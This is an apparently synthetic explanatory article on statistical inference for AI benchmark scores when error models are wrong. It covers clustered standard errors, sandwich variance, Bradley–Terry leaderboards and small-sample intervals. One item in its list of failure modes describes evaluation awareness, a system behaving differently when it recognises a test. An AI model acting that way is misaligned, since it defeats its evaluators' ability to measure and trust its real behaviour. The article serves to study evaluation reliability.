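# Statistical inference for AI evaluation when the assumed error model is known to be wrong

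## Evaluation scores as estimates, and the error models behind them

Statistical inference for AI evaluation means drawing conclusions about an AI system's performance from a limited number of test results, with a margin of error. The margin comes from an error model, a set of assumptions about how evaluation data vary around the truth. Typical assumptions are that the questions are independent of one another, that the grades are correct, that performance follows a curve of a known shape, and that nobody picked the result because it looked good. In AI evaluation these assumptions are usually false, and evaluators usually know it. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes how the data arose.

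### From questions to a score

Most evaluations start from a benchmark, a fixed set of items such as exam questions, pieces of software to repair, or harmful requests that a safe system should refuse. The evaluator gives the model each item one or more times, and each attempt is called a run. A grader then turns each response into a number, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The grader may be an answer key, a person, an automatic check, or a judge, meaning a language model used to grade another model's answers. The score is the average of the grades.

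*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests models on 615 questions, each with its own list of equally weighted criteria. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The share of criteria met is the score on that question, and the mean across all questions is the model's "Standard" score. A second score counts only the questions on which an answer meets every criterion. The two scores differ because they measure different things. The researchers used the bootstrap to compute error bars. They drew questions at random from the benchmark with replacement 500 times, recomputed the score each time, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

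Many publications report only an average score. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some relation between the two.

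### The terms

The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, and the evaluator should state it before choosing any method. The estimator is the rule for computing a guess at the estimand from the data (here, averaging the grades), and the estimate is the resulting number.

The other terms refer to what would happen if the evaluator repeated the whole study many times with new questions and answers, getting estimates that vary from study to study. Bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the estimand. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates, or the typical distance of one estimate from their average. A confidence interval is a range that the evaluator computes from each study by a fixed rule, and coverage is the share of repeated studies in which that range contains the estimand. A "95%" interval is designed to have 95% coverage, but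 whether it does depends on the error model.

Coverage is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true value, so researchers check it by simulation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, generated 200 artificial datasets for each value at each of several sizes, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it about 92.5% of the time.

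### A score of 79%

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each and gets 395 right. The estimate is 395/500 = 79%. Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the usual next steps; Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average of n right-or-wrong scores as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed share of right answers. Here p(1 − p) is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives 0.0182, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, since 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. That comes to 79 ± 3.6, or about 75.4 to 82.6. An interval half as wide would take four times as many questions.

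As a statement about how well the model handles questions of this kind in general, the interval has its advertised coverage only if all of the following are true:

- The 500 questions are a random sample from the population of questions that the evaluator cares about.
- Each question entered the sample independently, so that success on one carries no extra information about success on another.
- The data are complete: nobody dropped crashed runs or awkward questions.
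- The sample is large enough for the normal curve to be a fair approximation. (On a test of 20 questions, a perfect score gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd.)
- The grader marked every answer correctly.
- The prompt, the settings and the tools were the ones to which the claim applies.
- The evaluator would have reported this score whatever it had turned out to be.
- The training data contained no leakage, meaning test questions or their answers.
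- The model behaves under test as it behaves in use.

The formula rests on the central limit theorem, which concerns only independent draws and large samples. Everything else on the list is about where the ones and zeros came from, and no amount of care with the arithmetic will bring it to light. Jo and Wilson trace the usual practice to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model of human examinations in which

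observed score = true score + error

and the error averages zero and has no relation to the true score. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson argue, the equation needs further terms for the phrasing of the question, for settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers), and for the surrounding context. These terms push scores in a particular direction, so they do not behave like the error in the original equation.

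### Two estimands, two error bars

The phrase "of this kind in general" affects the calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is taken to sample.

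The distinction is much older than AI. According to *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), some early statisticians reasoned about a finite population that one could in principle list, and others about an infinite one. Student was in the second group, and wrote in 1908 that his indefinitely large population "need not actually exist". In Miller's framework, benchmark questions are likewise draws from a hypothetical, unseen super-population.

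In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, holds that performance on the fixed set is the right estimand for something like a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or for a handful of important open problems. For most benchmarks, Wang holds that people care about the underlying ability.

The two estimands need different error bars because chance enters in two places. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and a different set of questions would have been harder or easier. Write pᵢ for the model's chance of getting question i right and p̄ for the average of these chances. The variance of a single score then splits exactly:

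p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right comes from differences between questions, and the second comes from randomness in the answers. An error bar for generalized accuracy has to include both. An error bar for benchmark accuracy includes only the second, because the questions are fixed.

In the 79% example the left side is 0.1659, but we cannot tell from one answer per question how it divides. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, all the variance lies between questions, and the error bar for benchmark accuracy has zero width because the model would score 79% every time. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes the general point that no randomness is left once every member of a finite population has been observed. At the other extreme, the model has a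 79% chance of answering each question correctly, all the variance lies in the answers, and the two error bars are equal. Wang finds that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits real question-level results well. Under this distribution, the model's chance of a correct answer is near 0% or 100% on most questions, and exactly half the variance lies in the answers. With the average still at 79%, the example then works out as follows.

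| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy: standard error (95% margin) | Generalized accuracy: standard error (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points (±2.5) | 1.8 points (±3.6) |
| 10 | 0.4 points (±0.8) | 1.4 points (±2.6) |
| Unlimited | 0 (±0) | 1.3 points (±2.5) |

More runs eventually settle the first question but help with the second only up to a point, after which the evaluator needs more test questions.

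Using the familiar formula for benchmark accuracy is therefore a fairly harmless error, since it makes the interval too wide. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) similarly notes that in such experiments, variance estimates built for an infinite population are often reasonable, if cautious, for a finite one. The opposite mistake, reporting only the spread between repeated runs on the same questions, is more serious because it leaves out the error from the choice of questions. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and a second gets 52, both answering the same way every time. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but each count would vary by about 5 from one random set of questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that it is better in general. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its publication,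 notes that two real systems can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Random error and bias

The table covers only random error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Miller's warning against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores includes an example of bias, which more data would not reduce. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, a model's chance of answering correctly at its ordinary temperature is spread evenly over the questions between 1/3 and 1. Its expected score is 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is right on every question where its chance exceeded 1/2. Those make up three quarters of the questions, so its expected score is now 75%. If the estimand is performance at the ordinary temperature, the new procedure overestimates it by 8.3 percentage points, however many questions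 the test has.

Much smaller biases can also make an interval unreliable. Suppose a lenient grader raises the expected score from a true 77% to 79%, and the other listed assumptions hold.

| Questions | Standard error | Typical total error | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.7 points | about 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points | about 7% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | practically 0% |

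The typical total error is the square root of bias² + SE². As the number of items grows, it falls towards 2 points but no further, while the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong number. Messing (2026) describes the same effect for the choice of prompt and judge in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. With a single prompt and judge, their peculiarities affect every item, so coverage gets worse as items are added. Adding questions doesn't reduce that error, but averaging over several prompts and judges does.

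### Five ways the error model fails

1. Items are related. Questions about one passage of text form a cluster, a group whose outcomes go together, and so do ten answers to one question. Five hundred such results carry less information than 500 independent ones, and the usual interval is normally too narrow.
2. The curve or the latent score is wrong. Some evaluators fit a trend line, or infer a hidden "ability" from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and both the fitted number and its error bar then depend on a shape that the data may not have.
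3. The grades are wrong. Answer keys contain errors, and judges have systematic preferences, among them, as Arawjo notes, a liking for longer or more confident responses.
4. Somebody selected the result. The highest of several scores is partly the luckiest, and the resulting upward bias is known as the winner's curse.
5. The developer or the system responds to the test. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark or choose which version to submit, and a system with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, can act differently when it notices.

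When an evaluator knows that the error model behind a score is false, what they can still conclude depends on the kind of failure. Clustered questions can make the interval wrong while leaving the average unbiased. A curve of the wrong shape can still converge to a definite value as data accumulate, but this may not be the value the evaluator wanted. It is called the pseudo-true value, at which the wrong model comes closest to the real distribution of the data. If the grader's reliability is unknown, the data may only confine the true accuracy to a range. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, adding more questions of the same recognisable kind gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests but doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

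## What a wrong model estimates

The theory of pseudo-true values concerns maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a model. A statistical model with a parameter θ gives every possible dataset a probability. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that the model, with θ set to that value, gives to the data that the evaluator observed. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ with the highest likelihood. (Programs work with the logarithm, which turns a product over independent observations into a sum.)

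If some value of θ describes how the data arose, the estimate normally converges to it. In 1967, Peter Huber worked out what happens when no value does. Halbert White developed the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982), which showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, called the pseudo-true value.

### The closest wrong distribution

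Write g(x) for the true distribution of the data and f(x; θ) for the model's. As observations accumulate, the average log-likelihood per observation approaches its expected value under g. Lecture notes from Stanford split that expected value into two parts:

E[log f(X; θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D, where D = E[log( g(X) / f(X; θ) )]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. It is the average of ln(true probability / model probability) over data from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a model that treats it as fair, D = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082.

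The first term on the right, E[log g(X)], does not contain θ, so maximising the likelihood is equivalent, in the long run, to minimising the divergence. The value of θ that minimises the divergence is called the pseudo-true value, written θ*. It makes the model closest to the true distribution as measured by this divergence. An analyst who fits by another criterion has a different target, just as the mean and the median of skewed data are different quantities.

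### Three systems that beat one another in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise contests into one score per competitor. If A has score a and B has score b, the model puts the chance that A wins at

σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The difference a − b is the log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Arena, also called LMArena, is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two language models' answers. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model and rescales the scores to the range of Elo chess ratings. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

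Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates, while the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 100 systems, it describes 4,950 win rates with 99 numbers. It therefore cannot describe every pattern of win rates. For example, it cannot describe a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of matches every system wins half its games, and the maximum likelihood scores are all equal. Now let A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs. At the maximum, each system's fitted number of wins equals its actual number. For every two A–B matches, C plays one match against each rival and wins 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 of the two on average, which places its score exactly halfway between those of A and B. A wins 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 of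 its three. If d is A's lead over B, then

2σ(d) + σ(d/2) = 1.7

which gives d ≈ 0.32, or 56 Elo points. A leads C by half that, about 0.16.

| A–B matches for each match of the other pairs | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 Elo | 0 Elo | 0 Elo |
| 2 | 56 Elo | 28 Elo | 28 Elo |
| 10 | 124 Elo | 62 Elo | 62 Elo |

With the double schedule, the fitted model gives A a 54% chance of beating C, but A wins only 30% of their matches. It also makes C the favourite against B, although C usually loses to B. It is still the closest Bradley–Terry model to the data. Compared with equal scores, it reduces the divergence on A–B matches from 0.082 to 0.031 and raises it on the other two pairs to 0.118. Half of all matches are now A–B, so the average falls to 0.074. The schedule can put any of the three first while the win rates stay the same, since doubling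 the B–C matches instead would put B first and C last, and doubling the C–A matches would put C first and A last.

A cycle this strong is artificial, but the estimates can depend on the match schedule even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is now consistent, but Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two win rates would predict 69% for the third. With equal numbers of matches, A leads C by 94 Elo points. With twice as many A–C matches, the lead falls to 85, though the ranking stays the same. Real schedules are uneven. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that some pairs of models appear more often than others in Arena's data.

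### The sandwich variance

An error bar around the pseudo-true value needs a formula that does not assume the model is correct. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, derives it from the slope of the log-likelihood, meaning the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as θ changes. Each observation contributes its own slope, and two quantities matter:

- G is the variance of one observation's slope at θ*.
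- H is the average curvature there, or how fast one observation's slope falls as θ increases.

At the estimate the log-likelihood is at its peak, so the total slope is zero. At θ* the total slope is a sum of n independent terms that average zero, and its variance is nG. Moving θ by a small amount changes the total slope by about nH times that amount. The estimate therefore lies at a distance from θ* of roughly the total slope divided by nH, and the variance of this distance is nG/(nH)² = G/(nH²). With several parameters, G and H are matrices and the formula becomes

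variance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call it the sandwich variance because G lies between two slices of H⁻¹.

The textbook formula, H⁻¹/n, is right when G = H. A model's probabilities add up to 1 for every θ, and differentiating this identity twice shows that the variance of the slope equals the average curvature, provided both are averaged over data generated by the model. The real data meet this condition if the model is correct. Otherwise, the averages are over g, and G and H are equal only by coincidence.

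Nachman and Thaler (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, give an example in which the sandwich variance is the only correction an analyst needs. The model is a normal curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the data have a standard deviation of 1.3, so H is 1 and G is 1.3² = 1.69. The textbook 68% interval contains the true mean only about 56% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a textbook 95% interval would have 87% coverage. The estimate is the sample average, which still converges to the true mean, and the sandwich variance restores the coverage in large samples. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a fit with the wrong likelihood to recover a mean in this way. Clustered benchmark questions are usually a similar case, since only their error bar is wrong.

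The sandwich standard error can be larger or smaller than the textbook one. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) fitted a linear regression for the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the share of industrial property, the sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the textbook one, which moved the coefficient from 2.8 standard errors from zero to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was 42% smaller. They also note that the sandwich method needs a large sample, can be less precise than the textbook formula when the model is right, and is more sensitive to extreme data points.

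A large gap between the two standard errors is a warning. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that if misspecification is bad enough to make them diverge, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that it has biased nothing else. But a small gap does not mean the model is right, as the cyclic example shows. With equal schedules and tied scores, each match contributes (result − ½)² to G, which is ¼ whether the result is 0 or 1, and ½ × ½ = ¼ to H. The two matrices are therefore identical, even though the model gets every win rate wrong by 20 points. With the double schedule, the two standard errors for A's lead over B differ by only about 2%, so comparing them would not reveal the misspecification.

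### Is the target worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman objected to this whole approach in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006, cited here from a 2009 collection). If the model is nearly right, he argued, the textbook standard errors are nearly right too, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may give the correct variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. He could not see why anyone doing applied work should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

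Buja and colleagues reply that flawed models are unavoidable in practice, because some flaws go undetected and analysts tolerate others when a simple summary is useful. They define the target as the best approximation to the truth within the model, which exists whether or not the model is correct. This target still needs an interpretation. When a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, they interpret the slope as a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, with more weight on pairs that are far apart. The slope still describes the overall direction of the relationship, though they concede that some relationships have none, such as a parabola with the data lying evenly on both sides of its lowest point.

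The cyclic example is a good test of both positions. With 4,000 matches on the double schedule, the sandwich interval for A's lead over B is 56 ± 13 Elo points. A second evaluator who tests the same three systems with 4,000 evenly spread matches gets 0 ± 15. The intervals do not overlap, yet neither evaluator has made a statistical error, because each interval has its nominal coverage for its own pseudo-true value. Buja and colleagues predict this kind of disagreement when studies use the same model but differ in where they collected their data. On their account, the 56 points are the lead that best predicts the results of matches drawn from the double schedule. This quantity is well defined, and someone who wants a single score per system could use it to forecast votes on that platform.

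Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which system is better, so Freedman's objection applies to them. A's 28-point lead over C has a valid standard error, but C wins 70% of their matches, so the ratings favor the wrong system for anyone choosing between those two.

The reply includes a criterion that the Bradley–Terry score fails here. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls a target well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, meaning the conditions under which the analyst observed the outcomes. In a contest, the input is the pair of systems that meet. A's lead over B goes from 0 to 56 to 124 points as the schedule changes, so it is not well-specified. The same criterion applies to other fitted models, such as the logistic curve that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fits to success rates with task length as the input.

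The data are still usable after a failed test. One remedy is to make the schedule part of the estimand, for example by weighting every pair equally in the fit, however many matches it played. Another is to drop the model and report each system's average win rate against the others, weighting each opponent equally. Both methods give a three-way tie here, which is a fair summary of a cycle but doesn't show that one exists. A table of the three pairwise win rates would show it.

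### Intervals that stop shrinking

The sandwich variance includes a division by n, so the interval based on it shrinks towards zero width as data accumulate. The distance between the pseudo-true value and the quantity of interest does not depend on n. In the example, 400,000 matches on the double schedule would give A a lead of 56 ± 1.3 points. The extra 396,000 matches would narrow the interval but not reduce the pseudo-true value's distance from the quantity of interest.

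Nachman and Thaler, who are particle physicists, propose an interval that refuses to shrink below a certain width when the model fits badly. The usual likelihood interval for θ contains all values for which

Λ(θ) = 2 × (log-likelihood at the estimate − log-likelihood at θ)

is below a cut-off, 3.84 for one parameter at the 95% level. The well-tempered likelihood replaces Λ(θ) by Λ(θ)/γ, where γ measures how badly the model fits at the estimate. One choice of γ is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The analyst divides the total by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of counts minus the number of fitted parameters, and sets γ to 1 if the result is smaller.

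When the model is correct, γ is close to 1 and little changes, but when it is wrong, γ grows in proportion to n because more data make the misfit easier to detect. At any fixed θ other than the pseudo-true value, Λ also grows in proportion to n, which narrows the ordinary interval. Dividing Λ by γ cancels this growth, and the interval ends up √γ times as wide as the ordinary one, as if the analyst had only n/γ observations. Nachman and Thaler say that Λ grows at the pseudo-true value as well, but their own normal-curve example contradicts this, since Λ there averages 1.69 however large n is.

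In a simulated measurement of the strength of the force that binds quarks, Nachman and Thaler set the true value to 0.160 and gave the fitted model two wrong settings. The estimate was about 0.156. With 25,000 simulated events, γ was about 52, so the data counted as roughly 480 events. The widened interval therefore still contained the true value, while the ordinary interval had narrowed around the wrong value.

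The same recipe has a drastic effect on the 4,000 matches of the cyclic example. Three observed win rates and two free parameters leave one degree of freedom, and γ comes to about 580. The matches then count as about seven, and A's lead over B becomes 56 ± 330 Elo points. That interval is too wide to support any ranking, which is the right conclusion because the three systems have no order.

The method has weaknesses, some of which Nachman and Thaler acknowledge. The interval's width depends on the chosen test of fit, and a more sensitive test gives a wider interval. If the bias is large enough, the interval can still miss the true value too often. A deeper problem is that misfit and bias are different things. In the normal-curve example the estimate is unbiased, but with a true standard deviation of 1.3 and a chi-squared test on 50 bins, the method's effective sample size never exceeds about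 140 observations. The sandwich interval is clearly better there. Bias without misfit is a worse problem for AI evaluation. A lenient grader produces ones and zeros that a single success rate describes well, so γ stays at 1 and the interval keeps narrowing around the inflated score.

The tempered posterior is a related Bayesian method. A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution to get a posterior, a distribution over the possible values of θ. Under a wrong model, the posterior also contracts around the pseudo-true value. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η below 1. Setting η = ½ gives the data half their usual weight, which slows the contraction but doesn't stop it. To stop the contraction, η must fall as n grows.

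Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson derived such a rule in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2019). Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model having generated data within some tolerance of the observed data, whereas an ordinary posterior conditions on it having generated exactly the observed data. If distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the tolerance has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with η = α/(α + n). The n observations then count as αn/(α + n), which never exceeds α. With α = 100, 4,000 matches count as about 98 and 400,000 as just under 100.

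The analyst must choose α, which means deciding in advance how wrong the model may be. In the cyclic example, the divergence at the best fit was 0.074, and a tolerance of 0.074 corresponds to an α of about 13.5. With a flat prior and many matches, A's lead over B would then be about 56 ± 240 Elo points. An analyst who trusted the model more and set α to 1,000 would report about 56 ± 28 from the same votes and conclude that A is better. Nachman and Thaler mention one alternative, SafeBayes, which estimates η from the data by minimising a measure of regret.

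## Standard errors that do not assume independent questions

When related questions distort only the error bar, evaluators can keep the average and replace the standard error. Miller adapted the main tools for this from the social sciences and the literature on experiments. These tools cover clustered questions, repeated answers to one question, and comparisons between two models.

### Clustered questions

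Suppose the 500 questions on which the model scored 79% come from 100 reading passages, with five questions each. If the model misinterprets a passage, it may get several of the five wrong. The within-cluster correlation ρ measures how strongly results on the same passage are correlated. It is 0 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if the model always gets all five right or all five wrong.

For clusters of m questions each, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

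design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 stands for a question's own variance. Each of the m − 1 other questions in its cluster adds a covariance of ρ times that variance. With ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.2 = 1.48, from 1.8 points to 2.7. The 95% interval widens from 79 ± 3.6 to 79 ± 5.3, and the 500 questions carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the clustering by passage would publish a nominal 95% interval with about 81% coverage.

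Nobody needs to know ρ in advance. Write s for the score on a question and s̄ for the overall average. Miller's clustered standard error is then equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √( sum over clusters of [ sum of (s − s̄) within the cluster ]² )

For each passage, the evaluator adds up its questions' deviations from the overall average and squares the total, then sums these squares across passages. If results within a passage are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the formula gives roughly the usual standard error for independent questions. If they are positively correlated, the totals are larger and so is the standard error. This is the sandwich variance with passages, instead of questions, as the independent units.

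Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages of text, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Textbook SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
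|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | about 2,900 |

RACE-H, with little more than a third as many questions as DROP, therefore gives the more precise score.

More data does not fix the textbook interval. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on clusters of 100 to 300 strongly correlated cases. In one setting, the classifier correctly identified 70% of positive cases. The textbook 95% interval contained that figure in only 20% of simulated studies, whether they had 50 clusters or 200. The clustered interval contained it in 94% at both sizes.

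The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a cluster. Hong and colleagues define clusters at the highest level at which groups are independent. If several passages come from the same article, the article is the cluster. When nobody knows which questions are related, for example in a collection of attack prompts from many sources, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the clusters from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. They report mean absolute errors 4% to 73% lower on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts.

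### Several answers to one question

Repeated answers need the same adjustment. In the earlier example with ten answers per question and half the variance between questions, treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The within-cluster correlation is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of 5.5 gives the correct 1.4 points. Miller's procedure is more direct. It averages the ten answers to each question, then applies the usual formula to the 500 averages, or the clustered formula if the questions also share passages.

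Miller suggests increasing K, the number of answers sampled per question, until the average variance within questions, divided by K, is small compared with the variance between questions. In his example, the model's chance of success is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the reduction approaches two thirds as K grows. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, an evaluator can reach that limit without repeated sampling by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score.

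### Paired differences

When two models answer the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both and cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. The result is the same as

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions.

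Suppose model B gets 375 of the 500 questions right, or 75%, against model A's 79%. Only A is right on 55 questions, only B is right on 35, and the two are both right or both wrong on the other 410. The correlation between their scores is then r ≈ 0.5. Without pairing, A's lead is 4 ± 5.2 points, which is compatible with no difference. Pairing narrows the interval to 4 ± 3.7, which excludes zero.

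Pairing does not remove clustering, though. If the differences have a within-passage correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the interval for the lead widens to 4 ± 4.4, which again includes zero. The evaluator can check this by applying the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

An evaluator can use the same quantities to check beforehand whether a test is large enough. In one of Miller's examples, the differences between two models' scores have a variance of 1/9. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level then requires about 969 independent questions.

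### The hierarchical bootstrap

Some results have no convenient variance formula, such as a median over passages or a ratio of two scores. A bootstrap can supply the error bar, but drawing questions one at a time breaks up the clusters and brings back the 1.8-point standard error. The hierarchical bootstrap follows the structure of the data:

1. Draw 100 passages at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
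2. For each drawn passage, draw five of its questions with replacement.
3. If there are several answers per question, draw that many answers with replacement for each drawn question.
4. Compute the result from the drawn data exactly as for the real data.
5. Repeat the procedure several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

With small clusters, steps 2 and 3 make the interval too wide. The observed passage averages already vary partly because each rests on only five questions, and step 2 adds that variation a second time. In the example, the standard error is about 3.0 points when it should be 2.7. Drawing whole passages, with all their questions and answers, avoids the double counting. Including steps 2 and 3 does little harm when each cluster is large. Neither bootstrap is needed for a plain average, and Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless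 the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

### Too few clusters

Both the clustered formula and the bootstrap use the clusters in the data to estimate how much clusters vary. Suppose the 500 questions came from five long documents with 100 questions each. The clustered formula would then estimate the variance from only five totals. This estimate would tend to be too small because the formula measures deviations from an average computed from the same five documents. With C equal clusters, the estimate is on average only (C − 1)/C of the true variance. It is also very noisy with so few clusters, and the factor 1.96 does not account for that.

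If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed, a "95%" clustered interval has about 85% coverage with five clusters, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty. With C clusters, the interval can be corrected in this case by multiplying the standard error by √(C/(C − 1)) and replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value of the t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. For five clusters that value is 2.78, and the two changes together make the interval 58% wider. Very unequal clusters need more caution because one large document can dominate the average. A bootstrap over five documents is also unreliable because it can only resample those five.

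### Too few questions

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) can be unreliable on small tests, even when every question is independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) plotted error bars for a real 20-question test of tool use in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Some of the CLT-based intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond 0% or 100%.

They compare three better methods. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from θ rather than the observed score, so a perfect score no longer makes the standard error zero. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval excludes an accuracy only if, at that accuracy, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, is below 2.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 83.2% has a 2.5%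 chance of getting 20 of 20, so the exact interval runs from about 83% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, under which all accuracies are equally likely, and takes the middle 95% of the posterior.

The table applies all four methods to 20 questions. The last column gives the coverage for a model whose true accuracy is 95%.

| Method | 20 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right | Coverage at a true 95% |
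|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100 to 100 | 85.4 to 104.6 | 64% |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100 | 76.4 to 99.1 | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9 to 99.9 | 76.2 to 98.8 | 92% |
| Exact | 83.2 to 100 | 75.1 to 99.9 | 98% |

The normal approximation does badly here because such a model gets a perfect score 36% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. In their simulations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, both had close to the intended coverage at every size, averaged over many true accuracies. The normal and bootstrap intervals had much lower coverage than intended on small tests, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. However, the exact interval's coverage is at least 95% for every true accuracy. That guarantee may matter more than a narrower interval when testing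 whether the rate of dangerous failures is below a limit.

The simulations also included clustered questions. On small datasets, the clustered normal interval contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the method's own prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's.

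### Mixed models

The methods so far use only the scores and the grouping. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) adds a description of how the scores arise. In a common version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution.

Keller and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones in simulations and on results from 22 language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They computed three estimates:

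- The simple average is the mean score with the textbook standard error.
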